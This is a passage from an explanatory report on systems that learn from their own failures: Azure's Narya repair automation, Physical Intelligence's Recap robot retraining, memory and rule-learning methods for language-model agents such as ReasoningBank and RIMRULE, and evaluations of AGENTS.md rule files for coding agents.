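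A third signature, a disk timeout, shows why Narya keeps a minimum share of cases for actions that currently look worse. In January 2020, doing nothing seemed slightly better than moving the virtual machines. By late March, moving them was consistently better, and Narya switched to moving them, which it would not have done if it had stopped trying moves in February. The researchers never found out what had changed.

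A repair can have drawbacks besides interruptions. *NENYA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) addresses them for the database system behind Microsoft 365, where preventive action can slow the service and cost money. Since 2024, Azure has run a larger system built on Narya. Microsoft claims in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that this system reduced reboots by a further 36 per cent or more. The figure is the vendor's own and counts only reboots, while Narya's also includes lost contact with a virtual machine.

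### Repair storms

A repair that helps one server can do great harm when a program applies it to hundreds at once. Suppose a faulty network switch cuts off 300 of the 1,000 servers in a cluster. The servers are healthy, but they don't respond to the repair program, so it recreates their work on the other 700. This raises the load on those servers by 43 per cent. If they were running at 75 per cent of capacity, they would now need 107 per cent, so they start to time out, and the program moves their work to even fewer servers. This continues until the whole cluster fails, even though the program has followed its rule at every step.

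Operators guard against this with several kinds of limit. A retry limit caps how often a program repeats a repair on the same machine or job. It usually comes with growing delays, to give the cause time to clear. CloudCruise's *Maintenance Agent*, the documentation of a product that automates work on websites, describes a program that waits 10 minutes before first retrying an unavailable site and doubles the delay each time. The customer can set a limit of up to ten retries. Five retries take about five hours in total, and ten take about a week. The program also varies each delay randomly by up to 20 per cent, so that jobs that failed together don't all retry at the same moment. It doesn't retry a site that has closed permanently.

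Retry limits would not have protected the cluster, because each of the 300 servers was having its first repair. Protecting it requires a limit on the whole group. Narya caps how many servers in a cluster one rule can close to new virtual machines at once, and engineers can also limit how quickly it carries out particular repairs. Such a cap delays some helpful repairs in a real mass failure, but it gives engineers time to notice the switch.

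A circuit breaker suspends an action that keeps failing. Programmers use one to stop a program from repeatedly calling a service that isn't responding. For failing servers, a circuit breaker might stop automatic restarts for a failure signature after eight of the last ten have failed, and pass new cases to an engineer. After half an hour, it allows a single trial restart. If the trial works, automatic restarts resume, and if it fails, the half-hour wait starts again. Without the trial, the ban on restarts could become permanent, like the shopping agent's rule against the colour filter.

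### Diagnosis with language models

A language model can read an incident's logs and alerts, retrieve reports of similar incidents and suggest a cause and a repair. The old reports serve the same purpose as Microsoft's buckets, but the model matches them by meaning instead of by an exact label. This should reduce splitting, since "disk timed out" and "storage not responding" can lead to the same report. But it may lump more faults together, because engineers may describe a hung server and a server with a bad disk in almost the same words.

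Results so far come mainly from benchmarks and prototypes. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Intelligent Log Processing and Autonomous Debugging* (2025) reports that its system improved the accuracy of locating faults by 16.2 per cent on a dataset of cloud platform logs. Locating a fault is only part of the job, and how much it helps depends on the repairs available. In the example of the hung servers and bad disks, a perfect diagnosis reduces the average downtime from 76 minutes to about 66. The saving is small because a restart is a quick repair and also a fairly good diagnostic test, so an agent that takes more than about 10 minutes to reach a diagnosis would lengthen the average outage. A correct diagnosis is worth far more when the wrong repair can destroy data.

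*Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures* (Benzon, 2026) presents a prototype for handling failures in jobs that move and transform data. It separates diagnosis from the choice of repair, and both from the authority to carry out the repair and the check afterwards. The prototype uses a small learned table to choose between retrying the job, rolling it back, quarantining the data and calling a person. The separation keeps a plausible but mistaken diagnosis from leading directly to a harmful repair, though this has not yet been shown in production.

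An old incident report can also record a coincidence as a fix, as the shopping agent's memory did when the search service came back by itself. Reusing the supposed fix then makes the mistake look better supported. Suppose 60 per cent of network slowdowns end within ten minutes whatever anyone does. An agent that restarts a server each time, because an old report recommends it, will see the network recover 60 per cent of the time, and every recovery will add another apparent success to the record. Narya would show that the restart is useless by leaving some servers alone and comparing the results.

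## Retraining robots on their failures and on human corrections

Narya chooses between repairs that engineers wrote in advance. Engineers have no prewritten repair for a robot that keeps folding shirts with the collar face down, because the habit is in the weights of its policy. The detectors described earlier can stop the robot, but engineers usually have to retrain the policy to change how it folds the next shirt. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a retraining method called Recap, along with π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model trained with it.

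### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

These robots usually start by imitating recordings of successful runs, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Because the demonstrators rarely make mistakes, the policy gets few examples of how to recover from one. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a web page about the method, describes how a gripper that lands slightly off target leaves the robot in a situation unlike those in the recordings, so its next error is likely to be bigger.

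Suppose a robot makes one decision a second for 200 seconds and errs in 0.1 per cent of familiar situations. About 18 per cent of runs will contain an error, and if the robot could recover from each one, nearly all runs would still succeed. But if an error puts the robot in unfamiliar situations, where it errs 20 per cent of the time, it has an 89 per cent chance of erring again within ten seconds. Training on more recordings of perfect runs may lower the error rate in familiar situations, but it does little to lower the rate in unfamiliar ones.

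Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the steps. A mixture of the expert and the learned policy gathers the data, so the data include situations caused by the policy's own errors. The expert supplies the correct action for each situation, and the policy trains on these examples and all the earlier ones before the next round begins. A person can hardly specify the correct joint angles 50 times a second, so Recap uses a later variant in which an expert watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong.

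### Demonstrations, the robot's own runs and corrections

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first train a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then collect three kinds of data for each new task. They use demonstrations of the task to train a starting policy. In autonomous runs, the robot works on its own and a person marks each run as a success or a failure. In corrected runs, an expert takes over after a mistake, and the recording can include both the robot's part and the correction. For making espresso, the researchers collected 414 autonomous runs and 429 corrected runs. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used only autonomous runs, 300 in each of two rounds.

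Training a robot to copy all its own runs would teach it to repeat its mistakes. Discarding the failed runs could throw away three minutes of good work because of a failure at the end, and would keep any clumsy grasps in the successful runs. Training therefore requires a judgement on each part of a run, but a person has marked only the outcome.

### How the advantage is calculated

Recap scores each run by subtracting 1 point for every step, plus a large penalty at the end if the run fails. A second, smaller network, the value function, learns to predict the total score from the current moment to the end of the run, using the camera images and the instruction. In a successful run, this total is minus the number of steps remaining.

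The advantage of an action compares what followed it with that prediction:

advantage = points over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now

At 50 commands a second, 50 steps take one second. If the robot progresses exactly as predicted over those steps, it loses 50 points, the value rises by 50, and the advantage is zero. The advantage therefore resembles a residual, except that its "observed" side also contains a prediction.

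Take a robot about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. The value function predicts another 6,000 steps, or two minutes. The robot can grasp the handle straight or at a tilt. (Amin and colleagues rescale values to between −1 and 0, but whole steps are easier to follow.)

| Grasp | Points over 50 steps | Value afterwards | Value before | Advantage |
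|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −50 | −5,900 | −6,000 | +50 |
| Tilted | −50 | −6,400 | −6,000 | −450 |

The value after the tilted grasp is lower because, in earlier runs, robots holding the portafilter that way often struggled to insert it. When the robot struggles half a minute later, the value estimate already includes the expected delay, so the insertion gets an advantage near zero. The method can therefore attribute a failure to a mistake made much earlier.

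The training program labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own recent data count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they allowed only about 10 per cent. The policy trains on all the data, with the label added to its input as text. When the robot is in use, the label is always positive.

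Suppose that 40 of 100 recorded grasps were straight and 60 were tilted. Plain imitation would reproduce that mix. If 90 per cent of the straight grasps and 10 per cent of the tilted ones get a positive label, 36 straight and 6 tilted grasps are labelled positive. A policy that receives the positive label will grasp straight 86 per cent of the time.

Training leaves out the label 30 per cent of the time, so the policy also learns the overall mix of actions. This lets engineers strengthen the positive label's effect when the robot is in use. They divide each action's probability under the positive label by its ordinary probability, raise that ratio to a power β, multiply it by the ordinary probability, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With β = 1 the result is the same 86 per cent, and with β = 2 it is 98 per cent. High values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

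The labels could not have taught the robot a straight grasp if none of the recorded grasps had been straight. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning competition entry that used Recap-style labels, points out that all methods of this kind shift probability towards good actions that the policy already produces. Human corrections matter because they can add actions the robot would never have tried.

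### Results reported by Physical Intelligence

The most informative baseline is the same model trained on demonstrations of the task but not yet on the robot's own runs or on human corrections. Throughput means successful completions per hour, so it depends on speed as well as reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50 per cent over two rounds; success already near its maximum |
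| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Packaging boxes | 600 seconds | Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled after the second |

Human raters judged success, which exceeded 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry. The peer-reviewed version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues' *π∗0.6* (2026), adds a test on T-shirts and shorts that leaves out the autonomous runs. Training on demonstrations and corrections alone gave worse results than training on all three sources. Two established reinforcement learning methods had far lower throughput than Recap when they used the same data.

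In a narrower test, the robot folded a single orange T-shirt from a fixed starting position in which the earlier policy often left the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues conclude that Recap can remove a particular failure without human corrections. But the appendix to the 2025 paper lists 658 correction episodes for this experiment, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones, so it is unclear whether the robot improved without them. The shirt and its starting position stayed the same, so the test measured repair of a known failure rather than prevention of new ones.

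The paper reports continuous runs of 13 hours making espresso and more than two hours folding laundry in a home new to the robot. Physical Intelligence says the espresso run lasted from 5.30 am to 11.30 pm, which is 18 hours, and that the robot assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. An uninterrupted run can still include failed drinks, so the durations are weaker evidence than the success rates. Physical Intelligence also claims on its web page that espresso success more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If failures halved to under 10 per cent, success must have started at around 80 per cent or higher.

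All these results come from the developer. Peer reviewers accepted the paper for a robotics conference in July 2026, but reviewers don't normally repeat the robot experiments. Physical Intelligence has also reported that interventions per load of laundry fell by half when it added data from a partner, Weave, to the pre-training of an earlier model, π0.6. That model learned by ordinary imitation, so the result doesn't support Recap in particular.

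### Follow-up work and errors in the value function

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) tried Recap-style labels on a simulated robot arm that moves a chess king between named squares. They started from π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, and added the policy's own runs to the demonstrations, using 1,000 of each in one experiment and 10,000 of each in another. In 1,000 trials of each model, they found no measurable gain over imitating the demonstrations alone.

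The policy succeeded in 30 per cent of trials with the positive label, 26 per cent with no label and 24 per cent with the negative one. The label therefore separated better from worse behaviour, but the better behaviour only matched plain imitation. The study isn't a direct replication, because it left out the original's pre-training with labels and its human corrections (it tested an automatic coach, which gave no consistent gain). It also covered only one task, with one training run per setting. Still, it is good evidence that adding labels to a robot's own runs doesn't reliably improve the robot.

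Kripner and Straka's first value function was also too large and trained for too long, so it memorised its training runs. This ruins the labels. If the function has memorised that a run finished 6,000 steps after the grasp, for example, it predicts −6,000 at the grasp and −5,950 one second later, whether the grasp was straight or tilted. Every action in the run therefore gets an advantage of zero. They switched to a smaller network and monitored it on runs it hadn't trained on. Amin and colleagues reduce the same risk by mixing images and text from the web into the training data.

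Other groups have adapted Recap without testing the original claims. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses it for humanoid robots in shops, and *WCM* (2026) pairs it with a different value function. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and trained models were unavailable, so its comparison relied on an open-source reproduction and covered only learning from a fixed dataset.

### The cost and quality of corrections

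Corrections become less frequent as a robot improves. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the operator's share of the recorded steps fell from 15–20 per cent early in training to 0–3 per cent near the end, but the operator still had to watch every run. Corrections can also become harder to give. Amin and colleagues used no corrections in the T-shirts and shorts task because the robot was approaching the speed of its human teacher.

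Recap labels every correction positive, whatever the value function predicts, which makes sense if experts always act well. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined this assumption with eight people who supervised simulated robots, and found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. Experts working with real robots may do better, but a policy that treats every correction as good will also learn the bad ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt a run.

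*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses human corrections only in an initial stage. After that, when one of up to 96 robots fails, a program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches successful runs for similar moments. The shared policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. On a phone-packaging task, failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2, raising the success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, on two robots that had supplied no training data. People still had to mark outcomes and reset the scene. The short window can also miss the cause of a failure. If a robot fails to insert a portafilter because it grasped it badly half a minute earlier, the program will search for moments that resemble the failed insertion rather than the bad grasp.

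### Forgetting and removing a bad lesson

Training on a new task changes weights that older skills also use. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) states that models fine-tuned on robot data largely lose their original ability to handle images and language. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained robot models resist forgetting as they learn further tasks. Both can be right, because a robot may keep its manual skills after losing the ability to answer questions about a picture.

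Amin and colleagues limit the problem by restarting from the pre-trained model in every round and training it on all the data collected for the task. They also train a separate specialist for each task, so training on shirt folding can't make the espresso specialist worse. But their main tests measure each specialist only on its own task, so they don't show what other abilities it has lost.

Restarting can also remove a bad lesson. Suppose an operator's corrections taught the robot to slam the portafilter into the machine. Engineers could delete those recordings, or relabel them as negative, and repeat the round. The 2026 paper puts the average round at about 200 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, or roughly a day on a machine with eight. Finding the responsible recordings is harder, because the weights don't show which ones taught the habit. After retraining, the engineers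 would have to test the robot again. If the habit came from pre-training, restarting from the pre-trained model would bring it back.

A lesson can also become outdated. Suppose the café buys a new portafilter that works better with the tilted grasp, but the policy now tilts in only 14 per cent of runs. If the next round of training combines equal numbers of old and new recordings and labels them as before, the policy will tilt in only about 6 per cent. Fewer new runs will then show that tilting works, while the old runs in which it failed stay in the data. Recap doesn't discount old results as Narya does, so an engineer would have to notice the change and remove the outdated runs.

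## Lessons written from failed runs into agent memory and rule files

Retraining a robot with Recap is slow, and the lessons end up in weights that nobody can read. A language model agent can learn more easily, because it can describe what went wrong in a sentence or two, and a program can add that text to the context of a later run. This work usually starts from Reflexion, a 2023 method. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) describes a Reflexion agent as reflecting in words on past failures and using those reflections when it plans again. The paper objects that Reflexion and similar methods prepare the context for a single interaction, so the agent doesn't build up long-term knowledge. Later methods keep the lessons and supply them for other tasks.

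### How ReasoningBank turns a run into a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for agents that handle one task after another and never receive the correct answers. In one example, a customer asked for the date of their first purchase from an online shop. An agent without memory looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one.

When a run ends, the language model that controlled the agent also acts as the verifier. It labels the run a success or a failure based on the request, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply. It has no correct answer to compare with, so it uses criteria given in its prompt. If the user wanted information, the reply must contain it, and the agent must have taken the steps needed to establish it. For example, an agent that lists a shop's most-searched products without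 sorting them by number of searches has probably failed. If the user wanted to reach a page or change something, the model checks the agent's actions and the final page.

When a run is labeled a success, the next prompt has the model explain why the approach worked. When it is labeled a failure, the model reflects on the causes and writes advice for preventing a repeat. Each run can produce up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. The model is instructed to write advice that is not tied to one website or request. *ReasoningBank* (Yan and Lee, 2026), a summary of the work, contrasts a bare instruction to click "Load More" with a lesson from a failure, which tells the agent to first check which page it is on to avoid endless scrolling.

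A program then adds the lessons to a file, together with the request and the full trajectory. It doesn't merge, test or delete anything. When a new request arrives, the program converts it into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings) and uses it to find the most similar earlier request. The lessons from that one run go into the agent's instructions, and the agent has to state at each step whether it will use them.

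ReasoningBank keeps the first two parts of the triple of knowledge, evidence and conditions, but has no separate field for conditions. It uses similarity between requests instead. Nobody has to write conditions, but a lesson about buying shoes may be retrieved when a customer wants to return a pair.

### Results on websites and software

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank mainly on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. They compared ReasoningBank with an agent without memory and with two older kinds of memory: Synapse, which supplies past trajectories as examples, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which extracts reusable routines from successful runs. All three memories used the same storage and retrieval, so the comparison isolates the effect of what each method writes down. The table gives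 the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

The agents also needed fewer steps, averaging 8.3 instead of 9.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where the agent's fix must pass the project's tests, success rose from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent with Flash and from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent with Pro.

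The memory kept growing throughout these tests, and later tasks used the same websites as earlier ones. The results therefore show that an agent can improve as it works on familiar sites. Zhao and colleagues instead tested transfer with a frozen memory.

The evidence that lessons transfer between websites is weaker, though Ouyang and colleagues claim that they transfer well. WebArena has only 29 tasks that involve more than one site. ReasoningBank raised the number completed from three to four with Flash, from two to four with Pro, and from none to one with Claude. The hardest setting of Mind2Web, another benchmark, has 912 tasks from unfamiliar domains. The share that Flash got right from start to finish rose from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent, or from about 9 tasks to 15. Individual steps improved more clearly, with the agent choosing the right page element 40.6 per cent of the time, up from 35.8.

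### How much the failed runs add

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether adding lessons from failed runs to those from successful runs helps an agent. Of 187 shopping tasks, the agent completed 73 without memory, 87 with lessons from successful runs only, and 93 with lessons from both.

Adding failed runs did less for the older methods. Synapse went from 76 tasks to 78, and AWM fell from 83 to 79. AWM probably fell because its routines are meant to be copied, and a routine from a failed run is a bad example. ReasoningBank instead uses a separate prompt to turn failed runs into warnings.

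However, adding failures gained only six tasks out of 187, or 3.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 3.7 points for a success rate near 50 per cent. The experiment also covered only one website and one model. It supports the idea that failed runs contain useful lessons, but the evidence that memory helps at all is much stronger.

The verifier labelled 72.7 per cent of the shopping runs correctly. To see how much its errors mattered, the researchers simulated verifiers of different accuracy by flipping some of the correct labels at random. Success rates were similar for accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, and highest with perfect labels. The researchers conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to the verifier's mistakes.

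That may be too optimistic, because a real verifier's mistakes are probably not random. If it accepts the date of the latest order as the date of the first purchase, the prompt for successes will be used to produce a lesson about why looking at recent orders worked. The verifier will probably make the same mistake with the next customer, and the memory will then contain several lessons that are consistent with each other but wrong. An average success rate can hide such lessons, so later tests examine lessons individually.

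Retrieving lessons from more runs also lowered the agent's success rate. It completed 49.7 per cent of the shopping tasks with lessons from one earlier run, 46.0 per cent with two and 44.4 per cent with four. The researchers attribute the decline to conflicting or irrelevant advice. Retrieving a second run lowered the rate slightly more than leaving out all the failures did. Yan and Lee describe how simple checklists in the memory developed into more sophisticated advice over time, but the program only adds lessons, so the crude early versions stay in the file and the program can still retrieve them.

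A variant that uses more compute tries to identify what caused a failure. The agent attempts each task five times, and the model extracts lessons by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. This comparison is better evidence of a cause than a single failure, just as rerunning the long jacket query would have been. When the model picked the best of the five attempts, success on the shopping tasks was 55.1 per cent with lessons drawn by comparison and 52.4 per cent with lessons drawn from each attempt separately.

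### A playbook and three kinds of tip

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, maintains a playbook of advice that changes as the agent gains experience, rather than a separate lesson for every run. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes ACE as a cycle of generation, reflection and curation. The agent attempts tasks, a reflection step draws lessons from the attempts, and a curation step works them into the playbook.

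Keeping related advice together should make contradictions easier to spot than in ReasoningBank's growing file. But supplying the whole playbook gives the agent irrelevant advice, such as how to handle refunds when it is looking for a lamp. The right length for the document can also be hard to judge. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, which presents a rival to ACE, reports that its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens (short pieces of text) depending on the task. It also claims higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, though this is a competitor's comparison.

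Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, sort their lessons by what happened in the run. They use the checkout of an online shop as an example:

- A strategy tip comes from a run without problems. If the agent checked the cart, address and payment method before checkout, the tip recommends doing so.
- A recovery tip comes from a run that failed and then recovered. If checkout failed because there was no payment method, the tip says to add one before trying again.
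- An optimization tip comes from a run that succeeded wastefully. If the agent removed the items in a cart one at a time, the tip points to the command that empties it.

A system that looked only at failed runs would miss the last of these, since the customer got what they wanted.

A language model attributes a failure by tracing the trajectory backwards from the outcome, because an error that appears at step 15 may come from a bad decision at step 3. It distinguishes the immediate cause from the decisions that led to it and from the root cause. The attribution is still one model's interpretation of one run. Each tip includes a trigger for when it applies, concrete steps, and a link to the run it came from, so unlike ReasoningBank's lessons, it has all three parts of the triple.

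The researchers also break runs into smaller jobs such as logging in, fetching data and processing it. A tip about logging in to Spotify can then help with a task in a payment app. A model removes names and other details from the description of each job, and a program groups similar jobs so that the model can merge their tips. When tips conflict, those from successful runs take precedence over those from failed runs.

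Fang and colleagues tested the tips on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, with GPT-4.1 as the model. They extracted the tips from one set of tasks and tested them on another. In their best-known result, the share of scenarios completed rose by 14.3 percentage points, from 50.0 to 64.3 per cent (8 more scenarios out of 56). A scenario usually consists of three variants of a task, and the agent has to complete all of them. The share of individual tasks completed rose much less, from 69.6 to 73.2 per cent (6 more tasks out of 168). The gain was mostly in consistency across variants, which is valuable in a deployed system.

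The largest gain was on the hardest scenarios, where the share completed rose from 19.1 to 47.6 per cent (from 4 to 10 out of 21). The results again depended on retrieval. When a program took tips from only the three most similar earlier tasks, with a loose similarity threshold, the agent completed 66.7 per cent of tasks, which was worse than without memory. This seems to contradict ReasoningBank's result that retrieving one earlier run is best. The two systems store different things, so each probably needs its own experiments to find the right number to retrieve.

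### Choosing between one general rule and five specific ones

In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to keep the set of lessons small for agents that call software tools. Their method needs more information than ReasoningBank does, because each failed run in the training data comes with a correct one. A language model compares the two runs and writes an if-then rule. The rule goes into the collection only if it improves the agent's result on the task it came from.

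In one case, the agent had to find the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev, a medieval prince. It asked a genealogy tool for the grandfather directly and got no data. After this failure, the model wrote a rule to look up each relative in the chain, here the mother and then her father. It could instead have written a separate rule for each relation, such as one for maternal grandfathers and another for aunts.

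To choose between such rules, Gao and colleagues use minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that makes the explanation and the remaining data shortest together. They first translate the rules into a fixed vocabulary of symbols, so that wordy phrasing doesn't count against a rule. They then minimise this total:

total = α × symbols in the rules + data cost

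The number α sets how heavily length counts. The data cost depends on *n*, the number of recorded failures, and *k*, the number that the rules correct:

data cost = −*k* log₂(*k*/*n*) − (*n* − *k*) log₂(1 − *k*/*n*)

With base-2 logarithms, this is roughly the number of bits needed to record which failures the rules corrected. It is small when the rules corrected nearly all the failures.

Suppose there are 20 failed genealogy questions. One general rule, "look up the relatives in between, one at a time", takes 8 symbols and corrects 16 of them. Five specific rules, for grandfathers, grandmothers, aunts, uncles and cousins, each with an exception for cases where the tool accepts a direct question, take 50 symbols in total and correct 18.

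| Rules | Symbols | Corrected | Data cost | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rule | 8 | 16 of 20 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Five specific rules | 50 | 18 of 20 | 9.4 | 59.4 | 14.4 |

With α = 1, the general rule is clearly better, because the five specific rules use 42 more symbols to correct only two more failures. With α = 0.1, length hardly matters and the specific rules are better. Gao and colleagues choose the α that gives the best accuracy on the recorded failures. A program then starts with all the rules, tries removing each one or widening it from a single tool to a category of tools, and keeps each change that lowers the total.

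The formula has two weaknesses. First, its data term would be the same for rules that corrected only 2 of the 20 failures as for rules that corrected 18, because a list of nearly identical outcomes has a short encoding whether most are successes or failures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which the rules correct nothing, but argue that the program never reaches it because it starts from a good set of rules. Second, the data contain only failed runs, so the formula doesn't penalize a rule that makes the agent fail tasks it used to get right. A rule such as "always broaden the query" could therefore score very well.

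Even so, the rules helped on new tasks. With Llama 3.2, a small model, accuracy on the benchmark ToolHop rose from 26.5 to 31.1 per cent. On ToolHop questions with tools that were absent from training, it rose from 35.1 to 43.1 per cent, but there were only 51 of these questions, so the gain amounts to about four more correct answers. On BFCL, which has a larger variety of tools, accuracy rose from 50.1 to 56.6 per cent, and from 45.0 to 48.5 per cent on questions with unseen tools.

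Shortening the collection from 72 rules to 67 on ToolHop and from 151 to 121 on BFCL improved accuracy slightly. Having a language model merge the rules instead gave 52.1 per cent accuracy on the main BFCL test, compared with 54.8 per cent for the unmerged rules.

### Cheap, portable and easy to correct

These experiments are good evidence for using written lessons. ReasoningBank increased the average amount of text used per task by only 4.3 per cent compared with no memory, including the text for judging the run and extracting lessons, partly because the agent itself used less. RIMRULE can also work with few examples. On one part of BFCL, it learned four rules from 90 training tasks, and accuracy rose from 55.2 to 62.1 per cent on similar tasks and from 46.0 to 60.0 per cent on tasks with unseen tools.

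Written lessons also remain useful after a change of model. Gao and colleagues gave rules learned from the failures of Llama 3.2 or GPT-4o to other models. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and fell slightly in the other, from 58.1 to 57.4 per cent. Even rules from the weak Llama 3.2 raised the ToolHop accuracy of o1-mini, a model built for longer reasoning, from 53.2 to 57.4 per cent. A company that replaces its model every few months can therefore keep its rules, whereas it would have to repeat any training of the weights each time.

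Further training often works better than rules, though. Llama 3.2 trained on correct runs beat the same model with rules in three of the four tests, scoring 43.8 per cent against 31.1 on the main ToolHop test. The rules did better on ToolHop's unseen tools, with 43.1 per cent against 38.5. Using both was best in all four tests.

The greatest advantage of written lessons may be that they are easy to correct. Someone can remove a mistaken lesson, such as one that says to look for first purchases among recent orders, by deleting one line, but they have to read the file and notice the mistake first.

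### Rule files for coding agents

Programmers keep written lessons in a simpler form, as text files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that are stored with a project's code. Coding agents read these files at the start of a session. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and it typically describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Programmers can also use the files to record mistakes. If an agent edits a file that the next build overwrites, a programmer can add "don't edit the generated files, change the template", or ask the agent to add it.

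*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help agents complete programming tasks. The 138 tasks were bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents each attempted every task once without a file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file that a language model had generated using the command the agent's makers recommend. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed all the tests. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

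| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files lowered the average success rate by half a percentage point on 300 further tasks from 11 popular projects, which had no developers' files. Generated files also raised costs by 20 per cent on these tasks and 23 per cent on the others. Averaged over the four agents in the table, an attempt cost about 46 cents without a file, 55 with the developers' file and 56 with a generated one.

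The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of the code's organisation didn't help them find the relevant files sooner, probably because the descriptions repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the rest of the documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7 per cent on average. The researchers recommend including only necessary instructions that the project's documentation doesn't already contain.

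A line added after a mistake often fits that description, since the agent has just failed to work out the right behaviour from the code. The study can't confirm this, because it tested whole files and not these lines separately. Its measure of success would also miss some of their benefits, since an agent that annoys the team by using the wrong package manager may still pass every test.

The evidence is also mixed on whether context files reduce the time and text agents use. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found they did for agents from OpenAI's Codex family. That study didn't vary how the agents received the file, whereas the 2026 paper compares supplying the whole file with letting the agent retrieve the parts it needs.

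### More rules, less compliance

A team that adds two lines a week to its rule file will have more than 100 after a year. Even if each line is sensible, models become less reliable at following all of them as the number grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found this in every model it tested, even though the models followed individual instructions fairly well.

A model is less likely to follow every instruction as the list grows, partly because each one is another chance to fail. If it follows each instruction 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of 10 instructions in 60 per cent of runs and all of 50 in only 8 per cent. *When Instructions Multiply* also found that some instructions became harder to follow as more were added, which this calculation leaves out.

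*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a larger test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions to include particular words. The strongest models' performance was stable up to a point and then declined more sharply. This is a problem for anyone who maintains a rule file, because the first few dozen additions may do no visible harm. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists longer inputs, answers and conversations as further reasons for lower compliance. It also notes that an instruction's place in the list affects compliance.

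These tests are probably harder than following a typical rule file. A model told to include 100 particular words must follow 100 instructions in a single answer, whereas a coding agent fixing a date format can ignore the rule about database passwords. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between file length and success or cost. However, the developers' files in their study averaged 641 words and the longest had about 2,000, so the study doesn't cover files that have grown for years without being pruned.

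## Tests of whether failure lessons transfer and whether wrong ones persist

An agent that writes its own lessons may accumulate hundreds that nobody checks, unlike a rule file that a programmer can read in full. Whether this approach works depends on how often the lessons help with new tasks and how long the wrong ones last. ReasoningBank and similar systems learn from successes as well as failures, so their results don't show what an agent can learn from failures alone. Zhao and colleagues tested this by leaving out the successes.

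### Learning from failures alone

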